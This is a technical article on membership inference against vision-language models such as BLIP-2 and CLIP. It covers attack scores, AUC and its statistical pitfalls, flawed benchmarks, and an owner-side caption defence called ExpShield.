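# Defending image-caption training data against membership inference in vision-language models

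## Image-caption models and the question of membership

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a trained model's behaviour whether a particular example was in its training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. Researchers first studied the problem in classifiers, then in language models, and more recently in vision-language models, which either write text about an image or match images with text. These models learn from image-caption pairs, each made up of an image and whatever text somebody published with it.

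A successful attacker learns whether an example they already hold was in the training set, and the harm this does depends on what the training set contains. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) points to health data, where knowing that someone belongs to the case group rather than the control group reveals a diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with images. A lung cancer patient who is examined often accumulates X-rays and matching reports, which may be used to train a medical model. Anyone who has one of the X-rays and can show that it was used to train a model on cancer patients' records learns that the patient has cancer.

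### Two ways to train on a caption

Both kinds of vision-language model handle text as tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, but training uses the tokens differently in each.

A captioning model predicts them one at a time. The example that matters most here is BLIP-2, which Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, built by joining a ready-made image encoder (a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers) to a ready-made language model. Between the two sits a trainable module of 188 million parameters, small by the standards of the field. It condenses the picture into 32 vectors, and these go in front of the text as if they were its opening words. The language model then gives a probability to each caption token, given the image and the tokens before it. For an image $I$ and a caption $c$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

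$$L_{\text{cap}}(I,c) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(c_t \mid c_{<t}, I),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $c_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this number small. A token to which the model gives probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9, so a surprising name or number in a caption can outweigh a good many ordinary words. Take away the $I$ and what remains is the usual loss of a text-only language model. That is the main reason to think a defence designed for text could work on captions at all.

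A matching model never predicts the words of a caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They first tried caption prediction, but dropped it because it was slow. Their caption-writing network learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler network that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order. Replacing prediction with matching in the simpler network made learning another four times faster. CLIP therefore has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which produces a single vector, and training compares these vectors. A batch of $N$ pairs has $N^2$ possible image-caption pairings, of which $N$ are correct. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared about a billion pairings.

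Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, write the contrastive loss, as it is known, in this form:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(I_i,c_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(I_i,c_j)/\tau)}.$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, and $\tau$ is a temperature that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. The loss falls when an image moves closer to its own caption and further from the other captions in the batch. CLIP's full loss averages this with the loss for the reverse task, matching each caption to its image. The caption enters the formula as one vector, so a rare name in it affects the loss only by changing that vector. Unlike a captioning model's loss, this one has no separate term for the name, so a defence that interferes with individual hard tokens has less to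 act on.

The division is between training losses, and one model can use both. The first stage of BLIP-2's training combines a contrastive loss, a caption-generating loss and a yes-or-no matching task, while the second stage only generates text. But the evidence for defending captions comes from training on the caption-generating loss. *ExpShield*, presented in February 2026 by Liu, Tran and colleagues, is a method by which an owner hides extra characters or words in a text before publishing it. They tested it on one captioning model, BLIP-2, and no matching model. They fine-tuned the finished BLIP-2 on the captioning loss alone, using low-rank adaptation, a technique from *LoRA* (2021) that freezes a model's existing weights and trains small matrices added to its layers.

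### A game with a hidden coin toss

"Can an attacker tell?" needs a definition before anyone can measure it, and the standard one is a game. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A challenger draws a training set from some source of examples and trains a model on it.
2. The challenger tosses a coin in secret. On heads the challenger picks an example from the training set, and on tails a fresh one from the same source.
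3. The adversary receives the example, can query the model, and can draw more examples from the source.
4. The adversary guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time. Yeom and colleagues, whose earlier version of the game differs in small details, measure success as the adversary's advantage,

$$\text{Adv} = 2\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - 1,$$

which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for an adversary who is always right. It also equals the share of members the adversary correctly accuses minus the share of non-members wrongly accused. An adversary who is right three times out of four has an advantage of 0.5. The words "from the same source" carry a lot of weight. If the members were holiday photographs and the non-members satellite images, anyone could win without touching the model, and the score would measure nothing about what the model leaks.

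Membership usually leaks through overfitting, which means that a model does better on its training examples than on new ones from the same source. Training directly lowers the loss only on members, so the simplest attack computes the loss on an example and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough for an attack to succeed, and that in some settings the attacker's advantage is directly proportional to the gap between the loss on new examples and the loss on training examples. They also proved that overfitting is not necessary, by constructing a training procedure that barely overfits and still reveals exact membership through the model's answers. This result shows that a small gap does not guarantee privacy, but it does not describe how ordinary models leak, because someone has to design the training to leak.

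Hu and colleagues note that LLaVA, a widely used open model, was trained for only one to three passes over its 158,000 instruction-tuning conversations. When they trained such a model and compared its replies with the true answers for 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack AUC was about 0.57. AUC is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing. The result was weak partly because the attack used only the model's written output. A better attack, on sets of five examples at a time, raised the AUC above 0.8. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, trained BLIP-2 on about 3,000 pairs for up to 20 passes, and say they overfitted their models slightly on purpose. This is a fair way to test a defence, since there must be a leak to stop, but it probably overstates the danger to a single pair in a very large collection used for only one or two passes.

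### Pair, caption or image

With a text-only model, it is clear what the example is, but with an image-caption pair, membership can refer to the pair, the image, or the caption. Let $D$ be the training set, a collection of pairs. The pair $(I,c)$ is a member if it is in $D$. The image $I$ is a member if $D$ contains it with any caption, and the caption $c$ is a member if $D$ contains it with any image. If the pair is a member, so are its image and its caption. The converse does not hold, because $D$ might contain the image with another caption and the caption with another image, but never the two together.

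Attacks differ in whether they test for an image-caption pair or for the image or caption alone. Ko, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models*, test pairs. They give CLIP an image and its caption and guess "member" when the similarity is high, reasoning that CLIP's training maximises that similarity for training pairs. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, were the first to test images and captions separately in models that generate text. To test a caption, they feed the model an all-black image and measure its confidence on the caption's text. To test an image, they ask the model to describe it and measure its confidence in that description, so the attacker doesn't need the caption.

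Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, consider whether an image was in the training data to be the practical question, because an owner may have only the image while the trainer supplies the text. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack*, infer image membership with a single query and no access to the model's probabilities.

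Membership is hard to judge when one photograph has two captions. Suppose a woman posts a picture of her mother on her own site as "Ilse by the lake, the summer before she moved", and on a stock-photo site as "elderly woman beside lake". A trainer collects only the stock-photo version. The image is then a member, but the personal caption and the pair containing it are not. Yet training on the stock version may also have lowered the loss on the personal caption given that image, since the captions share a subject and the word "lake". An attack on the personal pair could then classify it as a member. By the definition this is a false positive, though the woman would reasonably say that the attack had correctly detected that somebody trained on her photograph.

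BLIP-2 was trained on many web images whose original captions may have been replaced. For each web image, BLIP-2's developers generated ten captions with an earlier model, ranked them together with the original by how well CLIP matched each to the image, and kept the top two. Each training step used one of the two at random. The image stayed in the training set even if its owner's caption was discarded, in which case any protection applied only to the caption was lost.

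There is evidence from CLIP that the pair question does not reduce to the other two. Wang and colleagues measure how far a CLIP model memorises a pair by comparing its alignment of the image and caption with that of a second model trained without the pair. They put 500 wrongly captioned pairs into a training set alongside 4,500 correctly captioned ones. The wrong pairs averaged 0.586 on this measure and the correct ones 0.440. The image and caption in a wrong pair can each be ordinary, but their combination is unusual, and the model apparently stores that combination. In the same experiments, Wang and colleagues traced more of the memorisation to the text encoder than to the image encoder. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who can alter only the caption, although they did not test such a defence.

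### Who can defend, and against whom

The trainer has stronger tools than the data owner. Deduplication removes repeated copies of an example so that the model does not fit it many times over. Differential privacy limits how far any single example can shift the result of training, with the limit set by a number $\epsilon$. Yeom and colleagues proved that no adversary's advantage in their game can then exceed $e^{\epsilon} - 1$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ this bound is about 0.105, so the adversary can do little better than guess. At $\epsilon \approx 0.69$ it reaches 1, which no adversary's advantage can exceed anyway, so this bound is useful only for smaller $\epsilon$. Differential privacy also makes training take considerably more computation. A more basic problem for owners is that the trainer decides whether to use these tools, and one who took the data without asking has little reason to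 do so.

The owner can change the data before release but has no control over it afterward. Liu and colleagues assume that the owner sees neither the rest of the training data nor the training procedure, and cannot predict which attack will be used. The owner may add hidden material but may not delete or replace anything, because human visitors to the page must still be able to read the whole original text. They also assume that the text is not already widely copied elsewhere, since an unprotected copy would defeat the protection. Their method, ExpShield, is meant to hide one example without affecting the model's general performance. This is a narrower aim than that of unlearnable examples, an older family of owner-side methods that alter data so that a model trained on it performs badly.

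When the defence alters captions before training, the model learns from the altered text, while the adversary receives the original and has to decide whether the owner's text was used. A caption therefore counts as a "member" if some version of it was in the training data. The defence also makes it harder for owners to detect their own captions, at least when they test with the original wording, and membership inference is one of the few ways they can gather evidence of unauthorised use.

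Whether any of this helps depends on the trainer. Liu and colleagues describe three kinds:

- The conservative trainer obeys crawling rules such as robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. A page that opts out never enters the training set, and there is nothing to defend.
- The moderate trainer ignores those rules and takes no privacy measures in training, but makes no effort to find and remove protections.
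- The aggressive trainer looks for protections and strips them out.

Liu and colleagues designed ExpShield to defend against moderate trainers. They argue that most misuse comes from negligence, and that deliberately stripping the protection would take a lot of computing and carry substantial legal risk. They also report some resistance to aggressive trainers, though they don't claim to have designed ExpShield for that case.

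The moderate trainer seems a reasonable target for web text, but the category is less stable for image-caption pairs. BLIP-2 rewrote and re-ranked captions to improve its training data, not to defeat protections. A moderate trainer who copies this recipe may still discard an altered caption, which would have the same effect on the caption as aggressive training.

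## Attack AUC and what it measures

An attack gives every example a score, and a higher score means that the example looks more like a member. The attacker picks a threshold and flags every example above it as a member. A lower threshold catches more members but also flags more non-members. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off for every threshold. It plots the true positive rate (the share of members flagged) on the vertical axis against the false positive rate (the share of non-members flagged) on the horizontal axis. Random guessing flags both groups at the same rate, so its curve is the diagonal.

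Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold just below 0.9, the attacker accuses one member and no non-members. Lowering it past 0.8 adds a non-member. By the time it has passed 0.4, the attacker has accused all three members and still only one non-member. The curve therefore runs at a height of 1/3 over the first third of the horizontal axis and at a height of 1 over the rest, and the area under it is

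$$\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac23\cdot 1=\tfrac79\approx 0.78.$$

This area is the AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It can also be calculated by counting pairs. The three members and three non-members form nine pairs. The member with 0.9 scores higher than all three non-members, and the members with 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than every non-member except the one with 0.8. The member therefore has the higher score in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 7/9. A tied pair would count as half.

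The advantage in Yeom and colleagues' game is the height of the ROC curve above the diagonal at one threshold, which here is at most 2/3. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no careful attacker would use. Over half of the horizontal axis, the attacker wrongly identifies more than half of the non-members as members. For this reason, many papers also report the true positive rate at 1% false positives, which is the share of members caught when only 1% of non-members score above the threshold.

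An attack with an AUC near 0.5, the value for random guessing, can still have a true-positive rate well above chance at a low false-positive rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, 50 members score above every non-member and the other 950 are mixed in with the non-members. Each of the 50 outscores all the non-members, and the rest outscore half of them on average, so the AUC is $0.05\times1+0.95\times0.5=0.525$. But a threshold just above the highest non-member score identifies those 50 members with no false positives. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identifies about 60 members, six times as many as guessing would.

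Liu and colleagues report the best AUC and the best true positive rate among four attacks, and their results show both kinds of disagreement between the two measures. On Enron emails protected by word splitting, no attack had an AUC above 0.684, yet one caught 11.9% of members at 1% false positives. On unprotected news articles, the best AUC was 0.966, but no attack caught more than 3.5% of members. A few non-members with very high scores can cause such a low true positive rate, because they push the threshold for 1% false positives above the scores of nearly all members. On BLIP-2, the AUC was 0.901 and the true positive rate was 5.7%.

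How far to trust an accusation depends on a third number, the share $\pi$ of members among the examples the attacker tests. The share of accusations that are right is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With 11.9% and 1%, an attacker who tests equal numbers of members and non-members is right in 92% of accusations. If only one example in a hundred is a member, the same attack is right in about 11% of them.

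### How far luck can move an AUC

An AUC comes from a finite set of test examples, and a worthless attack will rarely score exactly 0.5. If the scores of members and non-members come from the same distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. The standard error for $m$ members and $n$ non-members then follows from the Mann–Whitney test, an old test that counts the same comparisons:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}.$$

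With 300 members and 300 non-members, the standard error of the AUC under random guessing is about 0.024. About one random guesser in twenty will therefore score outside the range from 0.45 to 0.55, and an AUC of 0.53 on a test of that size is no evidence of a leak. With 1,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013, so even the 0.525 in the example above is less than two standard errors from chance. An auditor who looked only at the AUC could reasonably have dismissed that attack, even though it exposed 50 people.

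Detecting a small leak requires a large test set. When both groups have $m$ examples, the standard error of the AUC at chance is about $1/\sqrt{6m}$, so an AUC of 0.51 is two standard errors above chance only with about 6,700 examples in each group. The true positive rate at 1% false positives is even less reliable in a small test, because with 300 non-members, the three highest non-member scores determine the threshold.

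The formula holds only at chance, and for AUCs well above 0.5 researchers usually resample the test set many times instead. It accounts for variation from the choice of test examples, but not from retraining the model. It also assumes a single attack chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues report the best of four attacks, which will tend to have an AUC slightly above 0.5 even if nothing leaks. This is a cautious way to judge a defence, but it makes small departures from 0.5 harder to interpret.

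### How an attack scores a caption or an image

Liu and colleagues use four scores, all computed from the probabilities a model assigns to a text's tokens. For a captioning model, the attacker also supplies the image.

1. **Loss.** The attacker computes the training loss on the text, and a low value suggests a member.
2. **Loss against a reference model.** The attacker computes the loss under a similar model that never saw the example and subtracts the target model's loss from it. A large difference suggests a member. Liu and colleagues set aside a tenth of each dataset to train this reference model.
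3. **Min-K.** The attacker keeps only the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages over those. The idea is that an unseen text usually contains a few tokens that surprise the model badly, and that training on the text makes them less surprising.
4. **Compression-normalised loss.** The attacker divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, an ordinary compression program. Repetitive text is easy to predict and also compresses well, so the division should remove some of its unearned advantage.

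To see how they differ, suppose the model trained on "Ilse by the lake" but not on "dog on the beach", and count each word as one token. The model gives the words of the first caption probabilities of 0.01, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the words of the second 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. A reference model gives the same probabilities for the second caption, but only 0.0005 for "Ilse" and 0.15 for "lake".

| Score | "Ilse by the lake" (member) | "dog on the beach" (non-member) | Looks more like a member |
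|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.78 | 0.79 | the dog |
| Reference loss minus loss | 0.82 | 0.00 | Ilse |
| Loss on the hardest quarter of tokens | 4.61 | 1.61 | the dog |
| Loss per compressed byte | 0.074 | 0.033 | the dog |

Training made "Ilse" twenty times more probable, but the name is still harder to predict than "dog". Only the comparison with a reference model detects the increase, because it measures the change in probability regardless of how hard the caption was to predict before training. Captions are also too short for two of the other scores to work well. Min-K uses a quarter of the tokens, which is only one token in a four-token caption. zlib turns each 16-character caption into 24 bytes, so dividing by the compressed size doesn't change their order.

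All four scores need to know the correct next token, and an image, which enters the model as vectors, has none. Li and colleagues proposed a score in 2024 that avoids the problem by measuring how confident the model is, whatever it is confident about. Once the model has described the image, the attacker feeds the image, the instruction and the description back in and records the probabilities of all possible next tokens at each position. For each such distribution $p$ the attacker computes the Rényi entropy,

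$$H_\alpha(p)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha},$$

and averages it over the K% of positions where it is highest. A low average means that the model was confident even at its least certain moments, which suggests a member. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the unlikely tokens count. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 at $\alpha=0.5$, 0.33 in the limit $\alpha=1$ (the usual Shannon entropy), and 0.11 as $\alpha$ grows without bound and only the likeliest token matters. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69 whatever $\alpha$ is.

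On photographs, Li and colleagues' score reached AUCs of up to 0.743 against LLaVA and 0.795 against MiniGPT-4, both open models. For a while these results were among the main evidence that such models leak membership, but there is a problem with where the photographs came from.

### When the attack detects the collection

Li and colleagues could not split the models' training data at random because other people had already trained the models. In their first test, the members came from MS COCO, a standard collection of older Flickr photographs, and the non-members were photographs uploaded to Flickr from January 2024 onwards. In the second, the members were web images and the non-members were images that the image generator DALL-E 2 made from the members' captions. Each test had about 600 images. Both tests break the membership game's rule that members and non-members come from the same source.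 Cameras, fashions and file formats change over the years, and generated images have a distinctive look, so a high score may show only that the attack can tell the two collections apart.

Li and colleagues attacked GPT-4 and report an AUC of 0.815 on the DALL-E test, but they remark that GPT-4 had probably not seen the members in either test. The remark may be a slip. If it is right, the 0.815 cannot have measured membership, because GPT-4 had not trained on the supposed members. Li and colleagues knew of the general problem and also released artificial images for others to split at random before training.

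Researchers can check a benchmark by attacking it without using the model. In *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) turned each image into a vector with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and trained a simple classifier to separate members from non-members. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.949 on the Flickr test and 0.729 on the DALL-E test. It never queried the model under attack, so these scores could not reflect what that model had memorized.

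Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2026), in *FiMMIA*, did the same with cruder tools. They chose hand-made features, such as colour histograms and texture measures, over a pretrained network, and trained shallow classifiers on them. They evaluated the classifiers with five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. The table compares their AUCs with the best they found in the literature for attacks that do query a model.

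| Benchmark from Li and colleagues | Best published attack | Classifier that never queries the model |
|---|---|---|
| Flickr photographs | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| Flickr photographs, "2k" version | 0.740 | 0.986 |
| DALL-E images | 0.840 | 0.999 |
| Texts of 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| Texts of 64 tokens | 0.993 | 0.955 |

For images, a blind classifier that sees only the pictures identifies members better than attacks on the model do. For texts, the attacks beat the blind classifier, and some of the difference may come from memorization. But the non-member texts are new answers that GPT-4 wrote to the same questions, and a language model may respond to differences in style that a shallow classifier misses.

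One image benchmark, LAION-MI, passed. The blind classifier identified 1.11% of its members at a 1% false positive rate, against 2.42% for the best published attack. Emelyanov and colleagues say to expect 0 from a clean dataset, but random guessing that flags 1% of non-members also flags about 1% of members, so 1.11% is close to chance. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a failure proves that the member and non-member collections differ, but a pass doesn't rule out differences that the classifier's features miss.

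Miyamoto and colleagues tested the attacks on matching collections of members and non-members. They built a LLaVA-style model entirely from public data, so they knew every member, and chose 1,000 members and 1,000 similar non-members for each of its three training stages. They ran ten versions of the loss, Min-K and Rényi scores, got AUCs between 0.407 and 0.527, and concluded that the attacks do no better than guessing.

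That conclusion is fair for the last training stage, where the non-members came from a held-out part of the same dataset. The blind classifier scored 0.515 there, and the attacks scored between 0.484 and 0.527. The conclusion does not fit the AUC of 0.407, which is about seven standard errors below chance, too far for guessing to explain. An attacker who reversed the score would have an AUC of 0.593. The 0.407 comes from the middle stage, where members and non-members came from two different web collections and the blind classifier reached 0.583, its highest value on this benchmark. The attack was most likely detecting the collection again, but with the sign reversed.

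Gomez (2026) made the cleanest comparison, on a matching model, in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*. He first repeated the usual test, using a CLIP model trained on one web collection, LAION-400M, and non-members from three others. A classifier that only counted the words in the captions had an AUC of 0.984 and caught 96% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The plain similarity attack of Ko and colleagues had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79, depending on model size, and their strongest attack had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.94.

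For the matched test, Gomez trained a CLIP model on about 400 million pairs from a single shuffled web collection. Before training, he set aside 26 files of up to 10,000 pairs each as non-members, and afterwards he picked 26 of the training files as members. Both sets had their images resized and faces blurred in the same way. LAION-400M does not blur faces, so even a blurred face could reveal which collection an image came from in a mixed test. The comparison used 27,000 member pairs and 27,000 non-member pairs.

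| Attack on the matched test | AUC | True positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts only, no access to CLIP | 0.501 | 0.98% |
| Image-caption similarity | 0.511 | 1.07% |
| Ko and colleagues' strongest attack | 0.501 | 0.88% |
| Similarity averaged over random dropout | 0.526 | 0.60% |
| Gomez's loss-and-gradient attack | 0.535 | 1.75% |

The last attack needs the model's weights. It combines a pair's loss with the size of its gradient, which measures how strongly the pair would change the model's vectors if training continued. The gradient should be smaller for pairs the model has already fitted.

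In Gomez's results, both the dropout attack and the plain similarity attack appear to stay statistically above chance, although he writes that only the dropout attack does. With 27,000 examples of each kind, the standard error at chance is about 0.0025, so the dropout attack is more than ten standard errors above 0.5 and the plain similarity attack more than four. The leak in this model looks real but very small.

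Gomez also explains why it is small. With $N$ training pairs, each pair supplies about $1/N$ of every update to the model, so over $T$ passes its total push on the weights, and with it the extra similarity it gains over a new pair, is at most proportional to $T/N$. If the similarities of members and non-members both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, then

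$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Models trained for 32 passes on 4, 40 and 400 million pairs gave the similarity attack AUCs of 0.941, 0.625 and 0.511. The fit is good at the large end and looser at the small one: starting from 0.625 and making the gap ten times as wide, with the same $\sigma$, predicts 0.999 for 4 million pairs and not 0.941. The argument also covers only attacks on the overall similarity of a pair. It leaves open whether a model has memorised one face or one rare word.

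Liu and colleagues' small BLIP-2 test has a $T/N$ ratio about 800 times that of Gomez's smallest model, which greatly favours the attacker. This comparison is only a rough guide, because BLIP-2 trains on a different loss and the bound does not carry over directly.

### Many examples from one owner

A membership signal that is weak for one example can become strong when the attacker has many examples. A photographer, for instance, may ask whether a trainer used a whole portfolio. Hu and colleagues built four attacks based on this idea, none of which needs the model's probabilities. Three of them give the model each image with its question and measure how closely the reply matches the true answer.

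The best-equipped attacker has data similar to the target model's, trains an imitation of the model on it, and uses the imitation to learn how replies about members differ from replies about non-members. The next attacker has only a set of known non-members, and uses a statistical test to check whether replies about the suspect set are closer to the true answers on average. A third attacker has only the suspect set, and asks each question twice, at a low and a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are). At the low temperature, replies about members are closer to the true answers, and their similarity to those answers drops more when the temperature rises. The last attacker has the images without any text, asks for ten descriptions of each, and checks how similar the descriptions are to one another.

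These are their AUCs against LLaVA for detailed image descriptions, the kind of text closest to a caption. The similarity measure varies between rows.

| What the attacker has | Sets of 20 | Sets of 60 | Sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar data and an imitation model | 0.861 | 0.971 | 0.993 |
| Known non-members | 0.716 | 0.906 | 0.964 |
| The suspect set only | 0.637 | 0.761 | 0.833 |
| The images only | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

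Gomez's formula shows where the gain comes from. Averaging the scores of $k$ examples leaves the gap $\Delta$ between members and non-members as it was, but divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt k$. So

$$\text{AUC}_k=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{k}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}_1)\right).$$

A test on 300 members and 300 non-members could hardly distinguish a per-example AUC of 0.55 from chance. Combining 100 examples from one owner would raise the AUC to $\Phi(\sqrt{100}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.55)) \approx \Phi(10 \times 0.126) \approx 0.90$. Ten examples would give 0.65, and 400 would give 0.99. Even the AUC of 0.511 for the similarity attack on Gomez's web-scale model would rise to about 0.81 for an owner with 1,000 pairs.

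The calculation assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, that members and non-members have equal variance, and that the owner's examples are either all in the training set or all out of it. Normality matters least, because averages of many independent scores are close to normal anyway. Unequal variances change the formula somewhat but not the general conclusion. The result can be invalid if the scores are dependent or if only some of the owner's examples were in the training set.

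A real owner's examples are probably not independent. One person's captions share a style and a vocabulary, and if they are all easy to predict, averaging more of them doesn't cancel that out. If any two scores from the same owner had a correlation of just 0.1, the averaged AUC for 100 examples would fall from 0.90 to about 0.65, and adding more examples would barely raise it. Comparing the loss with a reference model's should partly correct for how easy an owner's captions are to predict. Hu and colleagues drew their sets at random from the pool of members or of non-members, so their examples were close to independent, and their AUCs are probably too high for sets that belong to one person.

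Their advice to use data posted after the model's release as known non-members needs the same caution. Li and colleagues chose their Flickr non-members this way. An owner who compares old photographs with new ones may detect a change in cameras rather than membership in the training data.

The all-or-nothing assumption is reasonable when a trainer copies a whole site, but less so when a filter later removes some of the captions. If only half of an owner's 100 captions reach the training set, the average gap halves and the AUC falls from 0.90 to about 0.74. Hu and colleagues tested mixed sets of 100 examples and found that the AUC stayed above 0.8 as long as fewer than a fifth of the examples had the wrong membership status.

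A defence therefore has to weaken the attack more than a single-caption test suggests. A method that lowers the attack's AUC on single captions to 0.52 looks perfect in a test with 300 captions on each side, but under the same four assumptions, an attacker with 100 of the owner's captions would still reach an AUC of about 0.69.

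## The risk to a single example

An AUC measures an attack's performance over a whole test set, which can differ greatly from the risk to the one caption an owner cares about. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, attacked image classifiers trained on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. With one threshold for all pictures, set to wrongly flag 0.1% of non-members, the attack identified 4% of members. They then used 20,000 trained models to set a separate threshold and measure the true positive rate for each picture. The rate for the most vulnerable picture was 99.9%.

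The 99.9% figure is probably somewhat too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) points out that models trained on halves of one fixed pool share much of their data, so they vary less than models trained on fresh samples would. As a result, models trained with an example look easier to distinguish from models trained without it than they really are. If the scores are normally distributed and all the variation comes from the choice of training data, correcting for this lowers the figure to about 90%, which is still more than twenty times the average.

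Aerni and colleagues also invented a deliberately bad defence, "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one particular example was in the training data and 0 otherwise. It gives that example no privacy and every other example perfect privacy. In a test on $n$ examples, no attack's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than $1/n$, so the defence looks better as the evaluator adds more examples.

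A shared threshold also gives some examples a higher false positive rate than others. A plain loss attack wrongly flags easy captions such as "dog on the beach" far more often than odd ones. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the size of the effect in an exact with-and-without comparison on the language model OLMo 2. At a 1% false positive rate, the attack caught 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once, compared with 16.5% when each kind of source had its own threshold.

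An owner also cannot judge an example's risk from the example alone, because the risk depends on the rest of the training set. A photograph of a boat on land is not unusual if the set contains many like it. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging a record's risk over different training sets marks many records as low-risk when they are not.

### Exposure and exploitation

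A measure for one example needs something to compare it with. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a model's training data and sorted all billion sentences of that form by their loss. The planted one came first. They called the resulting measure exposure and used logarithms to base 2. Liu and colleagues use natural logarithms and apply it to ordinary texts. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be a set of candidate texts, and let $\text{rank}_\theta(x)$ be the number of candidates whose loss under the model $\theta$ is no higher than that of $x$, counting $x$ itself. Then

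$$E_\theta(x) = -\ln\frac{\text{rank}_\theta(x)}{|\mathcal{C}|}.$$

An attacker who guesses candidates in order of loss, lowest first, reaches $x$ after $\text{rank}_\theta(x)$ guesses, so a higher exposure means less work.

Random numbers all start out equally likely, but captions do not, and "dog on the beach" would be highly exposed in a model that had never seen it. Liu and colleagues therefore subtract the exposure in a second model, $\theta_{\setminus x}$, trained in the same way on the same data without $x$. They call the difference instance exploitation:

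$$\text{Ex}(x) = E_\theta(x) - E_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x) = \ln\frac{\text{rank}_{\theta_{\setminus x}}(x)}{\text{rank}_\theta(x)}.$$

Take one caption among 1,000 candidates. Each model ranks the original wording, even when the owner published an altered version.

| Training data | Rank of the original caption | Exposure | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the caption | 200 | 1.6 | |
| With the original caption | 20 | 3.9 | $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ |
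| With the protected version | 180 | 1.7 | $\ln(200/180) \approx 0.1$ |

Training on the original cuts the attacker's work to a tenth. Training on the protected version saves 20 guesses out of 200.

Liu and colleagues found that, without protection, the texts with the highest exposure before training also had the highest exploitation after it. They attribute this to training concentrating on texts with high loss, but highly exposed texts have low loss, so the explanation seems to predict the opposite. The logarithm in the exposure scale could produce some of the pattern by itself, because the same drop in loss can raise exposure more for a text that started with a lower loss. If losses are normally distributed and training lowers a text's loss by one standard deviation, a text that started at the mean gains 1.15 in exposure, while one that started two standard deviations below it gains 2.8.

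The extreme values also depend on a fitted curve. To avoid scoring every possible candidate, Liu and colleagues fit a skew-normal distribution (a bell curve that may lean to one side) to the losses of a sample. Some of their plots show exposures of about 14, equivalent to a rank of one in 1.2 million. An estimate that extreme depends heavily on how accurately the curve fits the tail of the loss distribution.

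### Whether zero is enough

Liu and colleagues call a defence perfect, for a given training procedure and set of candidates, if exploitation is zero or below for every text. The original is then no easier to guess than if the trainer had never used it. They assume an attacker who knows all the other training data and the training procedure, and who can train the comparison model. They argue that a defence that holds against this attacker should also hold against the many who know less.

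I think that argument works for attackers who know less but not for attackers who measure something else.

Exploitation uses only each text's overall loss, and Carlini and colleagues themselves remarked that guessing in order of loss may not be the best strategy. Suppose that training on a protected version of "Ilse by the lake" raises the probability of "Ilse" from 0.0005 to 0.005 and lowers that of "by" from 0.5 to 0.05. The two changes cancel, so the caption's loss stays the same. If the other candidates' losses don't change either, exploitation is zero. Yet the name has become ten times more probable, and the loss on the hardest token, which an attack could use on its own, has fallen from 7.6 to 5.3.

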